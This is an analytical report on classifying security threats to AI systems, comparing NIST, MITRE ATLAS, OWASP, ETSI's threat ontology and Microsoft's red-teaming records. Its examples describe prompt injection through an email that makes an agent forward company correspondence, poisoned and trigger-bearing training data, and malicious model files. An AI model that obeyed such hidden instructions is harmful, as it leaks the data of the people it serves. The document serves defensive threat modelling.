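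- the surface it affects, such as memory or tools
- the boundary it crosses, such as the one between the agent and outside content
- the security property it violates
- the architecture, or arrangement of agents, in which researchers have tested it

A threat can have several labels under each property. The last property is about evidence, so an empty entry means that nobody in the reviewed studies tried the attack on that arrangement, not that it would fail. Most of the evidence in the 22 experimental studies examined in detail concerned single agents. The labels do not record the order of events, so the scheme can show that the web page, the memory and the payment were all involved, but not that one led to the next.

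### One email, filed six ways

The table shows how the schemes differ in practice by applying each one's categories to the email whose hidden instructions make the reception agent forward the company's correspondence to a stranger. Another analyst might choose some of the labels differently, particularly for ATLAS, where the entry depends on what the sender did beforehand.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the email goes |
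|---|---|---|
| NIST (Vassilev and colleagues) | System type, stage, goal, capability, knowledge | Generative AI; in use; privacy; control of a resource that the model reads; probably black-box |
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Tactic and technique | Reconnaissance, if the sender first found out which agent the company uses; later, exfiltration of the correspondence |
| NCSC's 2026 paper (Digital Watch) | Class of attack and goal | Model input manipulation, in order to extract data |
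| OWASP's 2025 list | Risk | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | One general definition with named types | Adversarial attack, through a crafted input |
| Baek and colleagues | Surface, boundary, property, architecture | Reasoning and tools; outside content; confidentiality and integrity; single agent |

The email fits all six, and the entries are compatible, but they would lead people to take different next steps. An engineer using the OWASP entry would look at the agent's permissions, while an investigator using the ATLAS entry would check the logs for earlier visits by the same sender.

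Some definitions fit the email less well. The NCSC has described prompt injection as something a user does to make a model misbehave, which would leave out an email from a stranger. The 2023 guidelines mention prompt injection, but the effects they list include letting "users" perform unauthorised actions and extracting sensitive information about the model. The sender is not a user, and the correspondence is not information about the model. These effects are only examples, so the guidelines don't exclude the email, but an analyst who treated the list as exhaustive could miss it.

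The NIST entry is the most detailed, and it shows how hard it is to give each attack a single category. Vassilev and colleagues describe almost exactly this case, a model in an email client that forwards messages to an attacker. Their index lists it as both indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039). If the email had contained instructions to send copies of itself to everyone in the address book, they would have discussed the attack under integrity instead of privacy.

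The index in NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, with the same identifier, NISTAML.018, each time. The taxonomy explains that some attacks are repeated because one technique can serve several goals, which is reasonable. But it gives model poisoning three different identifiers: NISTAML.011 when it harms availability, NISTAML.026 when it harms integrity and NISTAML.051 when it comes through the supply chain. The third identifier is based on how the attack arrives rather than on its goal.

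This can matter to anyone who files reports by identifier. Suppose a supplier delivers the same poisoned model to three customers. One finds that the model is useless and files NISTAML.011, another finds that it lets in a particular stranger and files NISTAML.026, and the third finds the alteration before using the model and files NISTAML.051. A search for any one identifier will find only one of the three reports. For prompt injection, the search would find every report, but the identifier would not show whether the attacker had stolen data or only slowed the system down. The taxonomy's text also includes two identifiers, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, that don't appear in its index.

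### Disagreements about words and about scope

Some of these differences are only about words, and a translation table would settle them. For example, Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial machine learning" for a field that studies attacks and also designs systems to withstand them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) defines it as the study of algorithms that can resist attacks, and the 2023 guidelines use it for the exploitation itself. In practice, the context makes the meaning clear.

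"Privacy" is similar. Security specialists would say that stealing a model's parameters breaches confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues classify it under privacy, as their field tends to, although it doesn't involve anyone's private life. The label might briefly mislead a lawyer, but both groups agree on what happened and that it was an attack.

NIST uses "evasion" for a method, altering an input so that a model gives a wrong answer, while ATLAS uses "defense evasion" for an aim, avoiding detection. A malware writer who disguises a program to get past an AI-based virus scanner is doing both. The stranger at the door uses the method without that aim, because he wants the lock to detect him and identify him as somebody else.

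Sources define "adversarial attack" differently, which matters when the phrase appears in a contract. The definition in EN 304 223 includes poisoned training data. In PortSwigger's account of a paper by the security company NCC Group, the term covers only slight changes to a model's input, and poisoning is a separate threat. If a buyer requires the lock's vendor to "test against adversarial attacks", the vendor could satisfy the narrower definition without checking the training photographs. The parties could avoid this by writing down which definition they mean.

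A translation table can't settle a disagreement about scope, because the parties know what happened but disagree about whether it counts as an attack on AI. Some definitions require an attack to exploit the way a model learns and infers. The stolen password would therefore fall outside NIST's taxonomy, whereas ATLAS has a tactic for stolen credentials. Definitions also differ on whether there has to be an attacker. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* covers only risks with "a malicious intent and a willing attacker", and leaves out safety, reliability and bias, whereas Article 15(5) includes model flaws. Another question is whether a user who gets round a developer's restrictions is attacking the system. For generative AI, NIST counts this as an attack.

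The official definitions and catalogues differ because they serve different purposes. A taxonomy of statistical attacks would be of little use if it also had to list every way to steal a password. A law that covered only failures caused by a proven attacker would leave people unprotected from a good deal of harm.

### Whether it matters

One defence of this variety is that different catalogues do different jobs. Official bodies already use them together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) relates the risks in its guidance on AI supply chains to NIST's taxonomy and refers readers to OWASP for language models. The British implementation guide refers to NIST, MITRE and OWASP. Vassilev and colleagues present their terms as a starting point, not a complete list. A developer who checks three catalogues is also more likely to find a threat that one of them has missed.

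This defence is convincing for people who want to find threats, but weaker for people who have to count them. In a table sorted by NIST's goals, the email has one entry if the analyst chooses privacy and two if she adds integrity. Ten such emails could produce ten entries or twenty, so an apparent yearly rise in attacks might only reflect a change of analyst.

People who exchange records can't always convert a label from one scheme to another. A report labelled "NISTAML.018" can't be converted into the NCSC's scheme, because the identifier covers four goals and the NCSC's grid requires a specific one. Converting in the other direction fails too, because "model input manipulation" in order to extract data could describe either instructions hidden in an email or a cleverly altered image. An organisation that stores only the label loses the facts needed to convert it. It would do better to record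 the method, the goal and the attacker's access separately, so that somebody could later work out the label in any of the schemes.

Unclear definitions also do more harm when they are binding. EU member states' standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 304 223, so they can't easily correct an unclear term in it with a clearer national one. New catalogues keep appearing, but they aren't binding. A company that finds Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) unhelpful, for instance, can ignore it.

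There is little direct evidence that the disagreement has harmed anyone. The closest evidence concerns military AI. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* worked through five scenarios and found that the difficulty of telling an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. Better vocabulary would remove only part of this serious danger, because two governments could agree on what an attack is and still not know whether a failed targeting system had been attacked. Common definitions would help each government say what it was accusing the other of and what evidence would disprove the accusation.

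## How the ETSI threat ontology is built

An ontology can record what a label such as "prompt injection" leaves out, including who attacked, what they wanted and which weakness they used. ETSI's ontology for AI is in TS 104 050, a 28-page specification. Much of it is background on intelligence, machine learning and what attackers might do with them, and the clause on the core relations is less than three pages long.

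### From a tree to a set of relations

ETSI starts from the threat tree in its older method. Below the four main branches, such as interception and manipulation, the tree has five entries: masquerade (pretending to be somebody else), forgery, information corruption, information loss and unauthorised access. ETSI places many attacks on AI under manipulation, with data poisoning as a form of information corruption and incomplete data as a form of information loss. The second placement is a poor fit because a training set can be incomplete without having lost any information, for example if a labelling firm never photographed anyone over sixty. ETSI concedes in a note that this kind of loss may come about quite differently in an AI system.

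The tree also can't link the steps of an attack or record one-sided trust, because its only relation is "is a". In an ontology, every relation has a direction, and the reverse can have its own name (the reverse of "modifies" is "is modified by"). An ontology also uses classes and attributes. In one of ETSI's examples, ransomware belongs to the class "threat" and the subclass "denial of service", and has file encryption as an attribute.

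People can write an ontology in either of two languages that software can process. One, the Resource Description Framework (RDF), represents knowledge as statements that each have a subject, a predicate and an object. ETSI's example is "ThreatAgent Enacts Threat", or in reverse, "Threat is enacted by ThreatAgent". RDF also has standard ways to declare a class, or to state that a particular thing belongs to one.

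The Web Ontology Language (OWL) adds definitions from which a program called a reasoner can work out facts that nobody entered. For example, an analyst could write ETSI's idea of a vulnerability as:

Vulnerability ≡ Weakness ⊓ ∃ exploitedBy.Threat

A vulnerability is any weakness that at least one threat can exploit. Once a caretaker records that burglars using the new scaffolding can exploit the loose latch, the reasoner automatically reclassifies the latch as a vulnerability.

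*Structuring Security*, a survey of cybersecurity ontologies by Lourenço, Adão and colleagues (2025), describes this kind of inference as especially valuable in a field that changes quickly. It also notes a trade-off, since the most flexible version of OWL does not guarantee that a reasoner can always reach an answer.

### The core model

ETSI explains RDF and OWL but presents its own model as a diagram with eight boxes and five named relations:

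- A system *is an aggregation of* assets.
- An asset *may have* weaknesses.
- A threat agent *enacts* a threat.
- The exploitation of a vulnerability *may lead to* an incident.
- A countermeasure *protects* an asset.

A vulnerability connects the owner's side of the model to the attacker's. It exists when a threat from the attacker's side can exploit a weakness on the owner's side, which makes an incident possible. An owner can therefore prevent the incident by removing the weakness, even if she has no influence over the threat agent.

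The diagram has no box for "attack", which is surprising given that ETSI began this work because people disagreed about what an attack on AI is. The text defines an attack as an instance of a threat agent enacting a threat. But the heading of an earlier clause describes attacks as an "instance of threat agent", which would make an attack a kind of agent rather than something an agent does. The definition in the text is clearly the intended one.

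ETSI's model has no class for attacks, which matters because an RDF statement joins only two things, while an attack involves an agent, a threat and usually a date. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (Oltramari and Kott, 2018) describes the usual solution, reification, which treats the whole relation as a thing in its own right. An analyst could create an entry called "attack 1" and write separate statements about who carried it out, which threat it realised and when it happened. ETSI's model permits this, but because it doesn't provide the class, different users may do it differently.

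The specification's table of actors, from data owners to outsiders, is also separate from the diagram. An ontology can give one person several roles. A dishonest worker at the labelling firm can be both a training data provider and a threat agent, whereas a simple tree would have to put him in one place. But ETSI doesn't connect the roles to the core classes. The table appears under the heading "Trust model" but doesn't show which actors trust which others, even though one-sided trust was one of the reasons for moving beyond a tree.

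### The poisoned photographs in eight statements

Suppose that in March a worker at the labelling firm puts false names on some of the photographs that the lock's vendor uses for training. Eight statements can describe the threat:

| | Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labeller | enacts | Mislabelling |
| 2 | Mislabelling | is a | Information corruption |
| 3 | Mislabelling | modifies | March photographs |
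| 4 | March photographs | have | Unchecked labels |
| 5 | Mislabelling | exploits | Unchecked labels |
| 6 | Model A | learned from | March photographs |
| 7 | Mislabelling | may lead to | Door opening to a stranger |
| 8 | Second check of labels | protects | March photographs |

The labeller is the threat agent and mislabelling is the threat. The photographs and the model are assets, the unchecked labels are a weakness, the opened door is an incident and the second check is a countermeasure. Under statement 5, the unchecked labels are also a vulnerability.

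Now suppose that the vendor sells three models. Models A and B learned from the March photographs, while model C learned from pictures that another firm labelled and checked. In October the first firm admits that nobody checked its March labels, and building owners ask whether their doors are safe. A program can answer with a query:

Find every *m* such that *m* learned from *p*, and *p* has unchecked labels.

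Statement 4 identifies the March photographs as *p*. Statement 6, and a matching one for model B, then give A and B as the answer. These statements give the owner of a lock that runs model C no reason to replace it. A plain list would contain mislabelling, unchecked labels, the March photographs and all three models, but it would not distinguish model C from the other two.

A spreadsheet with a column for each model's training data could answer the same question, but only because that column records a relation. The ontology is more useful when the chain of relations is longer. If the vendor made model D by training model A further on local photographs, a statement that D comes from A would let the program find D too. Finding D matters because ETSI warns that further training doesn't necessarily remove the poison.

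The answer depends on the relation "learned from", which is not one of the five ETSI names. ETSI explains in prose that training turns a compromised dataset into a compromised model, but its diagram comes from a general method for communications systems and doesn't link the two. This relation seems more worth standardising than most, even though users can add it themselves and it is reasonable for a standard to keep its core small. If one company writes "learned from" and another writes "built with", a program can't combine their records until someone specifies that the two mean the same thing.

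### What changed between 2022 and 2025

The 2022 ETSI report was 34 pages long and had no normative references (documents needed to apply it). The specification has two: the older method for analysing threats and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms.

ETSI uses ISO's terms, which gives its readers a vocabulary that people outside ETSI also use. But it also uses terms from its own report on the problems of securing AI, including the definition of artificial intelligence, and doesn't explain which source prevails if the two differ. ETSI lists that report among the references that are "not necessary" for applying the specification, yet elsewhere describes it as essential for understanding the scope.

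The largest cut was the chapter on risk assessment, which applied the older method's risk calculation to AI. Since that method is now a normative reference, ETSI had little need to repeat it. There is also some evidence that security practitioners don't think in these terms. Oltramari and Kott examined 34 posts from a security website, written between 2005 and 2014, each describing a specific risk. In 78%, the writer described a vulnerability and then a way to exploit it. Likelihood and the extent of the damage played almost no part. The sample is small, and people who post about software flaws may talk differently from people who set budgets, but a threat model without risk calculations may suit its users well enough.

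The cut also removed ETSI's list in the risk chapter, which the ontology needed, of four roles that AI can have in the model: threat agent, asset, countermeasure and threat. The specification gives only two of these their own classes, the AI threat agent and the AI-enabled countermeasure. It describes training data as a core asset but defines no class of AI assets. Although its scope covers AI as both attacker and target, its formal additions deal only with AI that attacks or defends.

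ETSI gives AI threat agents their own class, even though they are already threat agents, because they can observe the results of an attack and adapt. A similar argument supports a special class for AI models, which are already assets too. The 2022 report noted that an AI asset is "mutable", because its behaviour depends partly on its inputs, but this remark disappeared with the chapter.

The 2022 report also had a part on device ontologies, which referred to SAREF, for smart appliances, and a related oneM2M ontology, for connected devices more generally. SAREF has a class for functions that make something move, so an installer might have used it to link a threat against the model to the bolt on the door. The specification still lists both ontologies among its references but no longer discusses them. That is a fair omission, since securing AI involves more than devices, as ETSI observed in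 2022.

ETSI had called an AI threat agent an "instance" of a threat agent, which would make it a single individual. The specification clearly improves on this by calling it a "specialisation", meaning a subclass, so that individual programs can belong to it.

The document also changed from a group report to a technical specification. But only two sentences in its technical clauses contain "shall", the word ETSI uses to mark a requirement in its standards. Users must consider AI in relation to each part of the older method's account of an attack, and they must model a hostile AI agent as a specialised threat agent. An organisation could do both and still leave the poisoned photographs out of its records.

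### Does it define an AI threat?

ETSI states in the opening sentence that the document defines what an AI threat is and how to distinguish one from any other threat. The document's list of seven defined terms includes "cognition" and "predicate" but not "AI threat", so readers have to assemble the definition from other parts of the text. The overview gives the parts of a threat as an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action. The scope adds that AI may be the agent or the target, and the final clause provides the class for AI agents. Together these suggest that an AI threat is one in which the threat agent, the asset or both are AI.

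This definition is workable but broad. It would include a thief who guesses an administrator's password and copies the lock's model, which the NIST taxonomy leaves to traditional cybersecurity. ETSI may well want to include the theft, since the owner has lost the model either way. A definition in one place would have settled whether it does. The defence of the present arrangement is that a term's meaning in an ontology lies in its relations to other terms, which a one-line definition might hide, but that would be a good reason to give both the definition and the relations.

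The revision also left several references pointing to the wrong place. ETSI tells readers that clause 5 covers risk management in more detail, but that chapter is gone and clause 5 now describes the threat landscape. An annex refers to clause 4.5, which no longer exists. A reference to the older method's threat taxonomy now leads to an overview of OWL, because the source numbers have changed. These errors don't change the model, and a reader with the 2022 report can work out what ETSI meant, but readers who have only the specification may look for an explanation that isn't there.

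Another part of the document seems to promise more precision than it delivers. ETSI offers an equation "for illustrative purposes":

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + … + βₙ*X*ₙ + µ, where no βᵢ is zero

Here *Y* is the domain that the ontology describes, each *X* is a concept, each β is the relationship of a concept to the domain, and µ stands for concepts that nobody has identified. The equation can't be used to calculate anything, because "threat agent" and "weakness" are not numbers. It also represents an ontology poorly, because each β connects a concept to the domain as a whole, and no term covers the relation between a threat agent and a threat. The useful part is µ, a reminder that an ontology is never complete.

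The scope is also dated. ETSI limits the document to "weak AI", software that performs specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks, and repeats a remark from the 2022 report that anything approaching general intelligence or sentience is probably at least decades away. The face-recognition lock counts as weak AI under this definition, but a chatbot that translates letters, writes code and answers tenants' questions isn't limited to one pre-defined task. The specification doesn't mention prompt injection, and no dated item in its bibliography is later than 2020. The dated scope probably affects the examples more than the structure. An assistant that can do many jobs is still an asset with weaknesses, and the core relations apply to it unchanged.

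The lack of a machine-readable file is a more serious problem. TS 104 050 contains no RDF or OWL file and no pointer to one. In 2022 ETSI "strongly recommended" rewriting its older method as an ontology, but the specification drops this recommendation and doesn't carry it out. By Oltramari and Kott's distinctions, ETSI has published a vocabulary that people can share, with a diagram. It has not published a formal ontology, which would express its definitions in logic, or a computational one, which software could process.

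A shared vocabulary is still useful, because the original complaint was that people lacked a common understanding. ETSI is also not unusual in providing no file. In Lourenço and colleagues' tables for two fields, assurance and data privacy, only four of 21 works have an ontology marked as publicly available. But the omission matters more for a standards body, which writes an ontology for other people to use, than for a research group, which may write one mainly to test an idea. Without a file, every company that wants to run the query about the March photographs has to convert ETSI's diagram into code itself, and no two conversions are likely to match.

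### Two rivals

A team at Microsoft attacks the company's own AI products to find faults, a practice called red teaming. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the ontology the team uses to record its findings. Its five main parts are the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques as MITRE defines them (with the exact steps followed), the weakness and the impact. The team recommends starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it.

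In one case, testers attacked an application that used generative AI to process video. They scanned the services it used, sent it a malicious video file and gained access they should not have had, because one component was out of date. Their record lists reconnaissance, initial access and privilege escalation in that order, with codes from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and the steps needed to repeat the attack. ETSI gave multi-step attacks like this as a reason for moving beyond a tree, but its diagram has no relation to show that one threat makes another possible. ETSI also describes a public list of software weaknesses with a category for combinations that must all be present, but it didn't adopt anything similar for threats.

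Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow for an actor who means no harm. In another case, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the results by hand. They recorded the actor as an "average user", the weakness as model bias and the impact as the reinforcement of stereotypes. This case has no natural place in ETSI's model, because a threat there requires an agent who acts adversely on an asset, and the user only asked for a picture.

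The form doesn't always suit cases where the user is harmless. When the team tested how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, the record listed "defense evasion" as a tactic. A distressed person isn't evading anything, and the label seems to describe the testers' role-play. Unlike ETSI's, Microsoft's ontology defines a weakness as a vulnerability, so it can't distinguish a latch that burglars can reach from one they can't. It also has no separate class for assets, and each record concerns the system under test. This works well for writing up a finding, but it would be awkward for tracing one batch of photographs through several models.

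*An Ontology-Based Cybersecurity Framework for AI-Enabled Systems and Applications* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2024) presents an ontology that software can query, which ETSI did not provide. The two researchers, at KU Leuven in Belgium, converted ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, into RDF and published the files. They then added classes and relations for individual attacks and defences, and entered details from about 60 research papers.

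Preuveneers and Joosen wanted to record how attackers and defenders respond to each other. ATLAS lists defences against each technique but did not record which ones later attacks had broken. One research team, for instance, proposed blurring each image slightly before classifying it, to remove an attacker's changes. Other researchers later tested ten defences of various kinds and defeated them all, using attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence. A statement in Preuveneers and Joosen's ontology can link an attack to the defence it breaks, and other statements can give the paper, the dataset and how much the attacker knew. The lock's vendor could then search for image-model defences with no record of being broken by an attacker without access to the model.

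ETSI's model can express part of this. Its older method treats countermeasures as assets, so an analyst could record that a defence has a weakness and that a threat exploits it. But the model has no class for the evidence, so the vendor couldn't tell whether the break had only been shown on small test images or would also work on a camera above a door.

The KU Leuven ontology needs constant upkeep. It used a version of ATLAS with 14 tactics, and the July 2026 version has 16. If nobody has entered the paper reporting that a defence was broken, the vendor's query will list that defence as unbroken. The two ontologies could still work together. In Statement 8, a second check protects the March photographs, and linking that check to research on similar defences would show how far to rely on it. RDF allows such links between separate ontologies, but each term needs a published identifier, and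 the ETSI specification doesn't give its terms any.

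## How AI threats differ from threats to other software

ETSI's specification is meant to distinguish AI threats from all others, but its core classes come from a method for ordinary communications systems. Reusing those classes makes sense only if AI systems go wrong in broadly the same ways as other systems. ETSI and others point to several differences, most of which are real but smaller than they first appear.

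### What changes when behaviour comes from data

The building's old badge reader followed a programmer's rule to open the door if the number on the badge was on the staff list. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising a face. The lock's model learned its behaviour from labelled photographs, so whoever creates and labels the data directly influences what the model does, as the NCSC pointed out in 2022. ETSI therefore regards datasets as assets with a different type of relationship to the rest of the system. Copying a company's customer list leaves its software working as before, but changing the training photographs in effect changes the lock's software.

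The badge reader also depends on data, and anyone who adds a false number to the staff list can open the door. But the owner can find that number, see what it does and delete it. Each training photograph slightly shifts a great many of the model's parameters, and no part of the finished model corresponds to one photograph alone. Data is an old kind of asset, but its effect on behaviour is much harder to trace in a trained model, which is a reason to check data before training. The NCSC suggests having several people label each item and dividing a dataset so that no single labeller sees much of it.

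It is also why nobody can patch a poisoned model line by line. A programmer who finds a mistake in the badge reader's rule can correct the line and test the correction. In the model, the fault lies in the combined effect of parameters that also help to recognise employees, so the vendor usually has to retrain it. The owner may still be able to stop the harm without repairing the model, by returning to a clean earlier version, if she has one, or by adding an ordinary rule outside the model. If she knows the trigger is a certain pair of sunglasses, for example, the rule could be that nobody gets in wearing sunglasses. The NCSC recommends such rules outside the model, though it warns that they can limit the model's usefulness.

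AI systems are also harder to test. According to ETSI, the same inputs to an AI system will not give a single, testable output, partly because training includes random steps and two models trained on the same data may differ. This explains only part of the difficulty. Once trained, a model like the one in the lock normally produces the same list of numbers for exactly the same picture, and the right response to any picture of an employee is to open the door. But the vendor has no specification that covers every picture a camera might take, so it can only test a sample and count the errors. A chatbot is even harder to test, because many different answers may be acceptable and the software often chooses words partly at random.

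An owner who looks for tampering by counting errors can miss it. Suppose the lock wrongly rejects employees in 2% of attempts. In 10,000 attempts the owner expects 200 wrong rejections, but chance will typically move the figure by about 14 in either direction. The owner won't notice from error counts that an attacker's changes have caused ten extra rejections or let in one stranger on one evening. ETSI calls it "generally infeasible" to detect misuse of a model without seeing inside it.

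That seems too pessimistic about changes made after installation. The owner can keep a fixed set of test pictures, run them through the lock every week and check that the results haven't changed. It is simpler still to check the model file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Neither method helps if the model was poisoned before delivery, since the owner then has no clean version for comparison.

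### Inherited flaws and lost trust

Developers often start with a model someone else trained and adapt it to their own task. A poisoned parent model can pass its flaw on to the adapted model, but the NCSC explains that even a clean parent can help an attacker. If the lock's vendor started from a public model, an attacker can build a substitute from the same parent and use it to develop altered pictures. These are more likely to fool the lock because the two models share many properties.

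Some flaws appear only when the user converts a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes what can happen when developers compress a model for a small device, for instance by storing its parameters as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that the loss of precision triggers the flaw. The lock's vendor could test the full model, find nothing wrong, and then trigger the flaw by compressing the model to fit the computer behind reception. To catch this, the vendor would have to test the compressed version too.

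Ordinary software inherits flaws from shared components in much the same way. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the name of a component that nightly versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, depended on. The installation program preferred the public index, so developers got the attackers' package, which collected and sent out usernames, system files and other data. The main difference is that these developers could uninstall the package and install the right one, while a vendor can't remove a parent model from the model built on it.

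ETSI also describes "reputational compromise", in which the attacker wants people to stop trusting AI. Its example is an attacker who floods a security analyst with false alarms until she no longer believes the software. At the office, somebody might make the lock reject so many employees that they prop the door open. But a burglar can do the same to a conventional alarm by setting it off every night until the owner disconnects it. ETSI argues that users may be wary of AI because its reasoning is hard to explain, which might make such attacks easier, but it gives no real case. It also warns that users may trust a model too much, for example by assuming that an AI-based antivirus program will catch kinds of malware that were absent from its training data.

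### Three tests for an AI threat

A threat can be classed as an "AI threat" because its target is an AI component, because it exploits the way a model learns or infers, or because the attacker uses AI. A threat often meets some of these criteria but not others. The NIST taxonomy is organized around how attacks work, while ETSI's scope covers AI as both a target and an attacker.

A model file can carry malicious code just as a spreadsheet can carry a malicious macro, with the model serving only as packaging. Many developers save models in Pickle, a Python format that can run code when somebody opens the file, so an attacker can publish a working model with a harmful program inside. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that files exploiting the same weakness were still turning up there in early 2025. Keras, an AI framework,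 has added a safe mode, but it still loads older files in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker can supply an older file. A digital signature proves that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it, which doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. It is safer to open the file first on an isolated computer.

Stealing an access key has even less to do with AI, since the theft may be identical whether the key opens the vendor's payroll or the storage where it keeps its model. A thief with access to the storage can copy or replace the model, whereas access to the payroll involves no AI component.

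Model-serving software receives requests, passes them to the model and returns the answers. A flaw in this software that lets an outsider run commands on the server is an ordinary software flaw, and the vendor can patch it. ETSI calls such software a "traditional dependency", which analysts should still consider. Some attacks exploit both the model and an ordinary software flaw. LangChain, a framework that connects language models to data and tools, once had an arithmetic component that could run any code it was given. An attacker could write a prompt that made the model produce harmful code, and the component would run it. The developers could correct the programming mistake in the component.

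Hardware faults can be threats specific to AI or threats to software in general. Someone who disturbs a memory chip while the lock is in use may change some of the model's parameters. If he has calculated which few changes will make the lock accept him, he is exploiting the way the model infers, whereas random disturbance could damage any program in the same way. A worn-out chip might have the same effect without a threat agent, and in ETSI's terms that could be an incident but not an attack.

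In the first five rows of the table, a person acts without using AI. The last row is there for contrast.

| Case | Is the target an AI component? | Does it exploit learning or inference? | Does the attacker use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Doubtful, as the real target is the computer that opens it | No | No |
| Stolen key to the model's storage | Yes | No | No |
| Flaw in model-serving software | Yes, if the software around the model counts | No | No |
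| Deliberate hardware fault that alters parameters | Yes | Only if the attacker chose the changes for their effect on the model | No |
| Poisoned dataset | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-written email that tricks an accountant | No | No | Yes |

Whether an attack exploits a system's learning or inference seems the best guide to what is different about AI, because ordinary repairs may not fix attacks that do. An attacker's use of AI makes little difference to the repair. If a thief used AI to find an access key, the owner would still have to change the key. Classifying attacks by their target includes most of the cases, but they need quite different remedies, such as a new key, a software patch or a retrained model.

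However, it would be a poor guide to what a company should protect. Smith and Ingram argue that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who already has access to the computers. Such an attacker can slow the model down or make it less accurate by tampering with it directly. Someone who can replace the lock's model file doesn't need to calculate altered pixels. Recording the target, the mechanism and the attacker separately would be more useful, as with the catalogues' labels.

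### Is prompt injection an old problem?

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model processes text, so it passes the test of mechanism. Many security specialists nevertheless see it as a new form of SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The NIST taxonomy also compares the two. Both attacks, like several other well-known ones, work by getting a system to treat data as instructions. An applicant does this by hiding a line in a CV that tells a recruitment model to approve it. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the NCSC itself had suggested prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future".

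The NCSC published a different view in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, accepts that the two look alike but calls the comparison dangerous because the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no such division to enforce.

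David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally fix the fault in such a program, but he argues that they can't fix it in a language model and should limit the damage instead. He finds it attractive to have a rule that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The reception agent could then read a stranger's email, but while doing so it couldn't forward the company's correspondence, because the stranger couldn't either. It also couldn't issue the stranger a visitor pass without help, so the owner would lose some of the convenience she bought the agent for. David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

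His argument about the remedy is convincing, but prompt injection still isn't wholly new. The confused deputy is also an old category, though it describes the problem better. An ontology could record that SQL injection and prompt injection share a weakness, because both let untrusted text act as an instruction, and still link them to different countermeasures. His claim also concerns current language models, and he says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The history of SQL injection suggests that a remedy would not be enough by itself. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after they were first described, because few websites had dealt with the risk.

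### Scoring the door lock

ETSI's risk method gives a way to compare the lock with the badge reader it replaced. The analyst scores impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and likelihood also from 1 to 3. To find the likelihood, the analyst first adds up five scores for how difficult the attack is. The February 2025 edition of the ETSI method gives these weights:

- **Time** runs from 0 for up to a day to 19 for more than six months.
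- **Expertise** runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts.
- **System knowledge** runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets.
- **Opportunity** runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access. An attack with no window of opportunity scores 999, which rules it out.
- **Equipment** runs from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment.

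A high total means the attack is difficult. The analyst then considers how motivated and capable the threat agent is. Suppose a thief is fairly interested in the office's laptops and has modest resources. In ETSI's tables, this combination is a "moderate" threat level. For this thief, a total of up to 13 gives a likelihood of 3, 14 to 19 gives 2, and anything higher gives 1.

If the loss of some laptops has an impact of 2, the risk is twice the likelihood. ETSI calls a risk of 1 or 2 minor, 3 or 4 major, and 6 or 9 critical. The weights in the table are ETSI's, but the ratings for each attack are illustrative estimates. The first row is about the badge reader, and the other rows are about the face-recognition lock.

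| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an employee's badge | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6, critical |
| Alter a picture to fool the model | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 24 | 1 | 2, minor |
| Upload a false staff photograph | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6, critical |
| Mislabel training photographs, counting only the day's work | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 6, critical |
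| Mislabel training photographs, counting the wait until October | 19 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 1 | 2, minor |

A thief can choose the easiest attack, and on these estimates the worst risk is the same for both systems. The false staff photograph is as dangerous as the copied badge, although it exploits an unchecked upload page rather than how the model learns. An owner who worries only about altered pictures will therefore wrongly conclude that the new lock is much safer.

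Seven of the 24 points for the altered picture come from ETSI's advice to rate an attacker's machine-learning software as custom-made equipment, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. If someone published a ready-made tool and the analyst scored it as standard, the total would fall to 17, giving a likelihood of 2 and a risk of 4 (major). The score can therefore become outdated even if the lock doesn't change.

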